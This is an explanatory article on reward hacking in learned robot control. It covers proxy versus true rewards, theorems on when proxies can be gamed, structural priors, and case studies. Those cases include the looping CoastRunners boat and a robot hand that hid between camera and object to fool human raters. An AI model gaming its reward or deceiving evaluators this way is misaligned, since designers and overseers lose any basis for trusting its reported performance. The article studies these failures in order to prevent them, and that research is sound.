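# Reward Hacking in Learned Control, and Whether Built-in Models and Priors Prevent It

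## Learned control, reward and reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical score. Designers choose a score, such as the distance a walking robot covers or the points in a video game, to stand for a task. A trained system hacks the reward when it earns a high score through behaviour that does the task badly or not at all. Some authors prefer the term specification gaming. The problem affects robotics because many robot builders train controllers with reinforcement learning, and a controller with an excellent training score may make a robot rock in place instead of rolling as its designers expected.

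### How a controller learns

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. The *state* is the situation of the machine and its surroundings at one moment; for a legged robot, it includes the robot's joint angles and body speed. An *action* is a command the controller can issue, such as a target angle for each joint. The *policy* is the rule that maps the controller's observations to actions, and it is now usually a neural network. After each action, the system enters a new state, and a function the designer supplied returns a number, the *reward*.

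A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, since a step that gains ground now may cause a fall a second later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a second form:

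$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The term $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *occupancy measure*, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by this measure. A small reward that a policy can collect repeatedly may therefore outweigh a large one that comes once. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 every ten steps forever is worth about 10, while a single reward of 10 at step 200 is worth about 1.3.

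Trial and error on hardware is slow and damages equipment, so most training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present state and the action. In a typical example, *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a four-legged robot a quarter of a metre tall, modelled on TARS, the block-shaped robot in the film *Interstellar*. They trained policies for it in 2,048 simulated environments at once, and a run took less than 15 minutes on a laptop's graphics card. They rewarded progress in the desired direction and staying upright, and penalised energy use, large actions and pushing joints past their limits.

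The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms of its class. A policy-gradient method such as PPO runs the current policy, estimates whether each action led to more or less return than the policy usually obtains from that state, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more probable. PPO also clips its objective so that one round of updates gains nothing from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent. It then repeats the cycle with fresh data. The method receives information about the task only through the rewards, so it cannot correct them if they describe the task wrongly.

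Classical control starts from the other end, with a model of the system. The same robot illustrates this, because Sripada and Warrier also derived its gaits by hand. For rolling, the robot spreads its legs into the spokes of a wheel without a rim. While one spoke touches the ground the machine behaves as an inverted pendulum, with

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the lean from the vertical, $l$ the length of the spoke and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Each new contact multiplies the speed of rotation by $\cos 2\alpha$, where $2\alpha$ is the angle between neighbouring spokes. With eight spokes that angle is 45 degrees, so every footfall leaves about 71 percent of the speed. From these relations the two engineers worked out how hard a leg must push at each step to make up the loss, and the physical robot then rolled at about half a metre per second.

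That derivation uses no reward. The engineer chooses the motion and derives the commands mathematically. Such a controller can still fail, typically because the model is wrong. Sripada and Warrier assumed that the feet never slip, but on the real floor the feet slipped by 1 to 3 mm at each contact, though this did not disturb the gait. The controller will not drift into another behaviour that scores better, however, because there is no search over behaviours. The contrast with learned control is not absolute, since optimal control, a classical discipline, does minimise a stated cost, though ordinarily with a known model of the system. Reinforcement learning gives up the protection against drift in return for a wider range of behaviours. In simulation, the same robot learned a diagonal pacing gait and a frog-like hop that appear nowhere in the hand-made models.

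### Proxy reward and true reward

The *true reward* measures what the designer wants, and in most projects nobody writes it down. The *proxy reward* is the function that someone writes or fits to data, and that training optimises instead. Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Two cases from OpenAI are the standard illustrations of reward hacking in practice.

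OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, and they used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect this aim. The trained agent never finished the race. It circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as each reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

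*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which means extra reward for intermediate steps towards a goal, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. That score had worked well enough for human players, who already understood the idea of a race, but the learner had only the points. Nobody could have found this flaw by reading the reward function alone, because it depended just as much on the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, points out that the circling would probably never have appeared with a slightly different layout or without the lagoon.

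An obvious response is to stop writing reward functions and let people judge the behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains it for a general audience. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function that best explains these choices, trains the policy on it, and collects more comparisons where it is least certain. About 900 judgements, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The backflip looked better than the one the researchers got from a reward function they had spent two hours writing.

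Learning reward from human judgments did not close the gap between proxy and true reward. In one task, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but they rewarded it for appearing to do so to a person watching through one camera. The trained policy held the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this particular fault by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The fix was sensible, but it came after somebody had noticed the problem.

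### Three causes of a bad solution

A *degenerate solution* is a policy that training settles on even though it does not do the task. Not every degenerate solution is reward hacking, and engineers need to tell them apart because different causes need different fixes.

In a *specification error* the proxy reward scores the degenerate solution above the intended behaviour. In the boat race, for example, the loop in the lagoon earned more points than any boat could earn by completing the course. Longer training or a better algorithm would not have helped, because the optimiser had already found the behaviour that the score rewarded. Cases where the two behaviours score about the same fit the definition less neatly. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The trained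 arm turned the red block upside down. If the two blocks are about equally tall, flipping and stacking earn about the same reward and flipping is much easier, so the reward still needs to be repaired.

In a *search failure*, the intended behaviour would score higher, but training did not find it. Dharna and colleagues note that players complete the dungeon game NetHack so rarely that a reward for completion alone gives a learner nothing to learn from. The optimiser can also be at fault. When Schulman and colleagues removed the clipping from PPO without changing the rewards, the policy for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, ended up worse than the random policy it had started from, a problem that rewriting the reward would not fix.

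*Model exploitation* is behaviour that does well under a dynamics model (a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action) but badly in the real system, because the model is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game, and the agent moved in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from ever firing. A hand-written simulator is also a dynamics model and can be exploited in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible because of a bug in the simulator's physics.

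Usage in the literature is looser than this. Krakovna and colleagues treat the sliding robot as specification gaming, arguing that a designer who assumes the wrong physics has misspecified the task. Dharna and colleagues likewise count exploits of the environment as reward hacking. The argument has some merit, since the reward and the environment together define the task. But Dharna and colleagues also observe that a flawed reward generally needs to be replaced, while a flawed environment needs to be repaired. Someone with a misbehaving robot therefore has to know which is at fault before choosing a fix, and finding out requires a separate test.

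Fixing a search failure can also introduce a specification error or expose an existing one. Since agents complete NetHack too rarely to learn from it, researchers commonly train them on the game's running score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a public competition in 2021, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed. A reward may therefore have produced good behaviour so far only because the optimiser was weak. Skalse and colleagues cite a later experiment with Half-Cheetah, an environment that researchers had been using for years, in which improved optimisation led to cartwheels at a speed that broke the simulator.

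### Knowledge that does not come from the reward

A designer can also give the learner knowledge that it does not have to extract from the reward. Any such knowledge is a *prior*, in a broader sense than in statistics, and four kinds matter for control. Limits on states rule out regions that the system should not enter. For instance, many simulated walkers start over as soon as the torso drops below a set height. Structure in the actions restricts or centres the policy's commands, as when the designer locks a joint or lets the policy add only small corrections to a fixed base motion. A dynamics model, from physics or from data, predicts the results of the learner's actions. A reference behaviour is a recorded motion or an existing policy that training keeps the new policy close to. OpenAI proposed a similar remedy for the boat. Nearly all people steer for the finish, so a learner that imitates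 them should do so too.

The *Interstellar* robot gives some support to the case for priors. Sripada and Warrier tried and failed to obtain the rolling gait by adjusting the reward. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, the robot hopped like a frog and twisted. When the reward for angular velocity dominated, it rocked in place, which earned the reward without travelling anywhere. Sripada and Warrier then locked the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, so that the legs formed spokes, and kept a reward for angular velocity. Training now produced a roll that closely matched the one they had derived from mechanics.

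This evidence comes from one robot, and the learned gaits ran only in simulation. The lock may not be the whole explanation, since Sripada and Warrier also credit changes of posture and shaping of the alternating contacts. They don't report what return a proper roll would have received under the rewards that led to hopping and rocking. Without that number, we can't tell whether the failures were specification errors, in which rocking had a higher return than rolling, or search failures, in which rolling had the higher return but PPO never found it. The lock could have helped in either case, by removing the bad solutions from the *policy set* (all the policies the learner can express) or merely by making the good one easier to find.

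Those effects are very different, and only removal offers any protection against a stronger optimiser. A prior can also introduce a new way to fail. For example, model exploitation is possible only when there is a dynamics model. For each of the four kinds, we should therefore ask which degenerate solutions it excludes that reward design leaves open, and which it introduces.

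## When a proxy reward can be gamed

Removing policies from the learner's reach protects a designer only if the proxy is trustworthy on the policies that remain. Skalse and colleagues accordingly define hackability relative to a given set of policies. Let $\Pi$ be that set, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward and the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on $\Pi$ if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

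$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward are *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The proxy may still give equal returns to two policies that the true reward separates. Two kinds of unhackable proxy are of little interest. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, but a designer who could write one would have no specification problem. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same return, so it never reverses a ranking, but an agent can't learn anything from it. The useful question is whether an unhackable proxy can be neither equivalent nor trivial.

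Under this definition, a proxy can be gamed if some change in policy could raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, whether or not training would produce that change. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left the learning algorithm out of the definition. Deep reinforcement learning gives erratic and often suboptimal results, so they did not want to assume that a learner reaches the best policy or takes any particular path through the others.

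### Why the condition is so demanding

Return, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$, is linear in the occupancy measure $F^{\pi}$. We can treat each policy as a point with coordinates $F^{\pi}(s,a)$. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of all such points as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

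Each reward corresponds to a direction in this solid, along which return rises at a constant rate. Policies with equal return lie on parallel planes perpendicular to that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, their planes cross, and some moves from the crossing raise one return while lowering the other. Linear functions have the same slope everywhere, so two rewards that rank any policies in opposite orders also do so in every small neighbourhood inside the solid, whereas curved functions could conflict in one region and agree everywhere else.

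A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every individual action correctly. Suppose a robot chooses once between standing, walking and trotting. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the proxy has the right order but undervalues trotting. A policy that always walks earns 1 under both rewards. A policy that trots 40 percent of the time and otherwise stands earns an average of 1.2 under the true reward but only 0.8 under the proxy. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes the proxy hackable. If the robot had to choose one gait with certainty, the proxy would be equivalent to the true reward.

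The first theorem generalises this. A policy set contains an *open set* if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. The set of all policies qualifies. For any policy set $\Pi$ that contains an open set, and any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on $\Pi$,

$$J_1(\pi) \le J_1(\pi') \iff J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi') \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi' \in \Pi$$

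In words, only equivalent or trivial rewards are unhackable.

The proof starts from two policies that tie under the true reward. Small changes in action probabilities can move a policy's point in every direction the solid allows, so the open set contains two policies separated by a scaled-down copy of the gap between the original pair. There, the two rewards must have the same flat sheets of equal value, because otherwise some neighbouring policy would form an inverted pair. The closer pair therefore ties under the proxy as well, and by linearity so does the original pair. Every tie under one reward is then a tie under the other, and since there are no inversions, the two orderings are identical.

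The theorem needs no assumption about the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues show that it still applies if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best return, or only the nearly deterministic policies that a learner with a little exploration would use, because each of these sets contains an open set. However, the proof assumes finitely many states and actions, while a robot's joint angles and torques vary continuously, so the theorem suggests what to expect for robots but doesn't prove it.

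### Hackable proxies that do no harm

Nearly every proxy is hackable by this standard. It counts any inversion, however small, even between policies that no learner would ever produce. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the standard "clearly too restrictive" and ask only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some known policy.

The gait example supports this. Its proxy is hackable, but trotting is the best policy under both rewards, so a learner that fully optimises the proxy still learns to trot. This can happen often because a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the same corner usually stays highest when the function's direction turns only slightly. Karwowski and colleagues find that the damage occurs when the angle between the two rewards passes a critical threshold and the optimum moves to a different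 corner.

They also measured how often optimising a proxy reduced the true return. They generated small artificial environments, including grid mazes and random transition tables with up to 512 states, and drew a true reward and a second reward at random for each. They blended the two into ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true return. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return ended below an earlier peak. Most of the proxies must have been hackable, because blends like these are seldom equivalent to the true reward, yet about four out of five experiments showed no such drop.

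That figure doesn't carry over to hand-written rewards for robots, because it depends on how the experimenters sampled environments and proxies. A run whose true return never dropped may also have levelled off at a poor one. Skalse and colleagues cite a more worrying count by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

Skalse and colleagues concede most of the objection. They call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it is symmetric. Under it, a complicated behaviour that scores high on the true reward and low on the proxy counts as evidence of hackability, even though a learner is very unlikely to find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind, however, can turn up early in training and give the designer confidence in the proxy, and further optimisation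 then lowers the true return.

They suggest two softer definitions. One would ignore inversions in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. The other would weight inversions by how likely training is to encounter them, which requires knowing the path training takes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) develops a tolerance like the first, but for errors in a dynamics model instead of a reward.

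The strict definition is of little use as a pass-or-fail test of a reward function, because almost every reward function fails it. It is better suited to judging priors. A guarantee under the strict definition makes no assumption about the optimiser, so it still holds when someone replaces the optimiser with a stronger one. A guarantee under a weaker definition may not.

### What a finite policy set buys

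Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or by limiting the optimisation. Their second theorem covers a drastic version of the first remedy, a policy set with finitely many members. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. In its corrected form, the theorem runs as follows. Let $\Pi$ be a finite policy set whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. Then

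$$\text{for every } R_1 \text{ there is an } R_2 \text{ that is non-trivial on } \Pi,\ \text{unhackable with respect to } R_1,\ \text{and not equivalent to } R_1$$

The proof constructs the proxy. If the true reward is trivial, any non-trivial reward works. Otherwise, the proof treats the true reward as a vector and rotates it gradually until it points the opposite way, avoiding trivial rewards. This reverses every strict ranking between two policies. Each ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses, and because there are finitely many pairs, there must be a first tie. The proxy is the reward at that point, which ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward separates and reverses none.

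The condition that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line is a 2026 correction. Skalse and colleagues originally required only two policies with different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is not enough. If all the occupancy measures lie on one line, every difference in return is a multiple of the reward's slope along that line. If two policies with different occupancy measures tie, the slope is zero, so all policies tie and the reward is trivial. The occupancy measures of two policies always lie on a line, and any two non-trivial rewards rank those policies either the same way or in opposite order. The theorem holds if there are three policies whose occupancy measures are not on one line, and the broader conclusions of the original work still stand.

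This theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that the proxy a designer has written is safe. Its construction doesn't help the designer find a safe proxy either, because it starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

Safe proxies can also be rare. Skalse and colleagues worked through the possibilities for a system with two states and two actions, where the action chosen determines the next state. The system has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of those rankings. For each of the 12, a safe proxy can tie either of two pairs of policies, out of six, but not both pairs at once. Which two pairs these are depends on the ranking. If three policies tie, the fourth must tie as well. Someone who doesn't know the true ranking therefore doesn't know which differences between policies the proxy can safely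 ignore.

### A cleaning robot under two priors

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that may clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The true reward is $[1,1,1]$, so all three rooms matter equally. The proxy is $[1,0,0]$, because the designer mentioned only the attic.

The last two columns of the table show what happens under two priors constructed for this example. Under the first, the robot must clean both the bedroom and the kitchen or neither. Under the second, it must clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order, though it may stop at any point.

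| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return | Possible if bedroom and kitchen go together | Possible if the order is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 | yes | no |
| All three | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |

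Without a prior, the eight policies form 28 pairs. The proxy and the true reward rank only one pair in opposite order, but that is enough to make the proxy hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

Both priors cut the policy set from eight to four. Tying the bedroom to the kitchen keeps both policies in the inverted pair, so the proxy is as hackable as before. Fixing the order removes the inversion because it makes it impossible to clean the bedroom and kitchen without the attic. The number of policies a prior removes is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects against reward hacking.

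Even with the fixed order, the robot has no reason to clean the whole house. The proxy gives a return of 1 to every policy that cleans at least the attic, so a robot that stops there, without cleaning the bedroom, gets a perfect score. The proxy still counts as unhackable because the definition, which seemed too strict about inversions, allows ties between policies that the true reward ranks differently.

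Such ties are also fragile. Robot rewards usually include a penalty for energy. If the penalty is 0.1 per room, the proxy returns under the fixed order become 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so stopping after the attic is now strictly best and the ranking of the last three policies is the reverse of the true one. Randomness has a similar effect, even without the penalty. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean all three rooms or none, it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it above the coin toss while the true reward ranks it below. Policies trained with methods such as PPO also choose their actions at random during training.

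Even without priors, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. If the designer had asked for the attic and the bedroom, with proxy $[1,1,0]$, there would be no inversion among the eight policies. Overlooking differences in value can also be harmless. If the true rewards are $[1, 1.5, 2]$, a proxy of $[1,1,1]$ is unhackable. But if the kitchen's true value is 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more than both together. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which omissions are safe, so the designer would have to compare sets of rooms under the true reward.

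### Locked joints and families of gaits

Structural priors in robotics seldom leave a finite policy set. Sripada and Warrier removed some actions by locking the outer hips of their robot, but the network could still respond to every state with any distribution over the remaining actions. We can treat the locked robot as a new system with a smaller set of actions. Its policy set contains an open set, so the first theorem still applies, with the same caveat about continuous states. The same holds for a network that adds bounded corrections to a fixed base motion. Either prior may remove the worst inversions, but it can't make an ordinary proxy unhackable.

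A stronger prior replaces the network with a family of motions with a few adjustable numbers, such as the frequency and length of a stride. There are infinitely many such policies, but they form a thin surface in the space of all policies, and almost any small change in the action probabilities leads off it. The family contains no open set, so the impossibility theorem does not apply, and it is infinite, so the theorem that guarantees a safe proxy does not apply either. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite families without open sets where a proxy with ties is safe, and others where the same proxy ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

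A proxy reward can be gamed even when a controller has only one adjustable parameter. In a hypothetical gait, speed is the only setting and the proxy rewards speed. The true return rises with speed up to one metre per second, then falls because the robot starts to slip. Any two settings above one metre per second therefore form an inverted pair, in which the faster setting has the higher proxy return but the lower true return. If the designer caps the speed at one metre per second, both returns rise together over the remaining range, and the proxy becomes equivalent to the true reward. This equivalence comes from the cap rather than from the small number of parameters. The designer has to know where the true return starts to fall to set the cap correctly.

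### The three places where a prior can act

The occupancy measure depends on the dynamics as well as on the policy. If $T$ stands for the dynamics, that is, the probabilities of each next state, then the learner's problem is to choose

$$\pi \in \Pi \quad \text{to maximise} \quad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_T^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A prior can change the policy set $\Pi$, the dynamics $T$ or the objective, here the reward $R$. The locked hip could be any of the three. A designer could leave the hip command out of the network's outputs, which changes $\Pi$. A mechanic could bolt the joint, which changes $T$ because the network may still issue the command but the joint doesn't move. Or the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the hip leaves 90 degrees, which changes $R$.

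Of these, only restricting the policy set can take a problem outside the first theorem, and only if the restricted set contains no open set. Changing the dynamics can't, because the theorem holds in every environment, but it can affect which inversions matter. Without the lagoon in CoastRunners, the game's score would presumably still misrank some pairs of policies, but the high-scoring loop would be gone. Resetting a simulated walker when its torso drops similarly prevents the policy from collecting reward on the ground.

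Model exploitation is a similar problem. Even with a perfect reward function, a learner with an imperfect world model ranks policies by the wrong occupancy measure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a parallel impossibility theorem for this case.

Designers can change the objective by adding penalties, rewards for intermediate steps, or rewards for following a reference motion. If these terms depend only on the state and action, the total is another proxy reward, and the first theorem still applies. But if a penalty for departing from a reference policy depends on the action probabilities, the total is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, and the argument from flat sheets does not apply.

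The learner can trade terms in the objective against one another, which it can't do with a physical constraint such as a bolt. If moving the hip incurs a penalty of 1 but lets the robot earn a reward of 2 by rocking in place, the optimiser will favour rocking despite the penalty.

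## Writing the reward terms

The objective for a physical controller usually has many terms to trade. Designers assemble the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t, a_t)$$

Each $r_i$ measures one aspect of the behaviour, and the designer sets its weight $w_i$. Task terms measure progress or accuracy, such as how closely a robot's speed matches the commanded speed. Effort terms penalise energy use, torque or abrupt commands. Style terms favour a particular way of moving, such as keeping the torso level. The same pattern applies outside robotics. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) gives the example of rewarding drag reduction and penalising the power the actuators use. Weighted sums have produced good gaits without any structural prior, but each kind of term tends to fail in a different way.

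Effort terms fail when their weights set the wrong trade-off between effort and task reward. If the weight is too low, the policy gains speed through violent commands. If it is too high, the robot may stop moving, and this can happen suddenly as the weight rises. Suppose a walking robot's reward is its speed $v$ in metres per second, minus an energy penalty of $0.5v^2$ and a fixed penalty $k$ for stepping at all. The reward for walking, $v - 0.5v^2 - k$, peaks at $0.5 - k$ when the robot walks at 1 metre per second, while standing still gives 0. At $k = 0.4$ the best policy walks at 1 metre per second, and at $k = 0.6$ it stands still. The best policy does not slow down before it stops, so the designer gets no warning as $k$ increases.

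Style terms fail because they reward what the designer guesses good performance looks like. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a published reward that penalises changing lanes. Good drivers seldom change lanes needlessly, but the penalty also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a racing game, another team rewarded staying near the centre of the track and found that this stopped the car from taking the best line.

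Task terms can measure the wrong quantity. They can also measure the right quantity with a function that is too flat near the target.

### Two faults in a humanoid's reward

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents a flat task term and a missing style term in the reward for a simulated humanoid. The single-author study used one training seed and ran only in simulation, so it shows how these faults arise but not how common they are.

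Bora's task term for speed was a Gaussian kernel, a popular choice because it is smooth and bounded:

$$r_{\text{track}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(c - v)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the commanded speed, $v$ the actual speed and $\sigma$ the width, which Bora set to 0.5 metres per second. When the command is zero, a robot earns 1 for standing still and $e^{-0.16}$, or 0.85, for drifting at 0.2 metres per second. The trained policy crept forward whenever the command was to stand.

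To see why, let $g(v)$ stand for every other effect of drifting on the return. Stepping slightly forward may, for instance, be easier to balance than standing still. For a drift $v \ge 0$, the total is

$$f(v) = \exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + g(v)$$

The kernel has zero slope at $v = 0$, so $f'(0) = g'(0)$. If $g'(0)$ is positive, however small, some drift earns more reward than no drift. Near zero, drifting loses about $v^2/\sigma^2$ from the kernel but gains about $g'(0)v$ from $g$, which is larger when $v$ is small enough. With a slope of 0.4, for example, drifting at 0.05 metres per second gains 0.02 and loses 0.01.

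A narrower kernel reduces the drift but can't remove it. For small drifts, the best speed is about $g'(0)\,\sigma^2/2$, so halving the width cuts the drift to a quarter. Narrowing the kernel also makes learning harder. A robot whose speed is wrong by 1 metre per second receives a reward of 0.018 at a width of 0.5 but only about one ten-millionth at a width of 0.25, which gives the learner almost no indication of how to improve.

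Bora instead added an L1 penalty, $-\lambda|v|$, which is proportional to speed, so its slope doesn't shrink near zero. Just to the right of zero, the slope of the total reward is $g'(0) - \lambda$, which is negative if $\lambda$ exceeds $g'(0)$. Just to the left, it is $g'(0) + \lambda$, which is positive, so the total has a local peak at zero. With a weight of 1.5, applied only when the command was to stand, the measured drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The designer still has to choose $\lambda$ larger than $g'(0)$, an incentive that nobody has written down. The peak is also only local, so a quite different behaviour could still score higher by gaining much more through $g$.

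The humanoid's waist had the opposite problem, since no reward term measured it. Bora removed the waist penalty for rough terrain because it came from the configuration of another robot, which turns with its hips. The waist then sat at its 45-degree limit on every step. If the rest of the reward rises even slightly as a joint turns one way, and no term opposes the movement, the best angle is at the end of the joint's range.

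The training statistics did not reveal the twisted waist, because the designer had taken normal posture for granted and did not record it. The twisted policy had a mean reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 percent of cases, while the corrected policy had a mean reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3 percent. The rewards are hard to compare because the reward functions differ, but the twisted policy's lower fall rate appears to be a real advantage.

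A quadratic penalty $-\mu(q - q_0)^2$ on the waist angle $q$ would pull the joint off its limit if $\mu$ is large enough, but it is flat at the resting angle $q_0$ and so allows a small permanent twist. Bora instead gave the policy a target waist angle and rewarded it for matching that angle, using a Gaussian kernel 0.2 radians wide. That makes the joint useful, but small errors still lose little reward. An error of 0.06 radians, close to the averages Bora reports at the end of each training stage, reduces the term by only about 9 percent.

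Drifting and twisting were both specification errors, so more training would not have fixed either.

### Nine misspecified rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested more systematically how such faults interact with the strength of the learner. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated settings and trained policies of different sizes on each. They sorted the faults into three types. In *misweighting*, the proxy contains the right quantities with the wrong weights. In *ontological* misspecification, it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed as a measure of congestion. In *scope* misspecification, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

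| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true return fall in larger policies? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | yes | yes |
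| Epidemic policy | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | no | no |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid (video game) | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | no | no |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | yes | no |

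The best-known case concerns cars joining a highway from a ramp. The policy controlled the acceleration of some of the cars. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

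In four of the nine settings, behaviour of this kind appeared abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions* and warn that extrapolating from smaller policies would miss them. In most settings, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across trajectories even where hacking occurred, so checking that correlation alone would have given a designer little warning.

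The experimenters also measured capability in ways other than network size. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true return in the traffic task while the proxy return stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, more accurate information about infections lowered the true return slightly. Longer training eventually lowered the true return in Riverraid under the misweighted proxy, although the table shows no such fall with larger networks. The count of five hacked settings out of nine therefore depends on which kind of capability the experimenters vary.

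Whether a result counts as reward hacking also depends on how Pan and colleagues define the true reward. In the insulin task, larger policies reduced patients' health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as hacking because they define the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money. Someone who cared only about health would have called the same result a success. The stopped cars are stronger evidence of hacking, because leaving passengers on the ramp serves no plausible aim for a highway.

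One of the four misweighted proxies led to hacking, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine examples that the experimenters chose can't establish a rule, but they suggest that designers should question what each term measures before tuning its weight. The experiments also don't show how often the trend holds elsewhere, and the later count by Karwowski and colleagues comes from small artificial environments rather than control tasks.

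Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad policies automatically by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. They tabulate results for three detectors, each of which scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50.

### Checks before training

A designer can find some faults in a reward without training anything. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks and apply them to rewards from 19 publications on autonomous driving, ten of which they study closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

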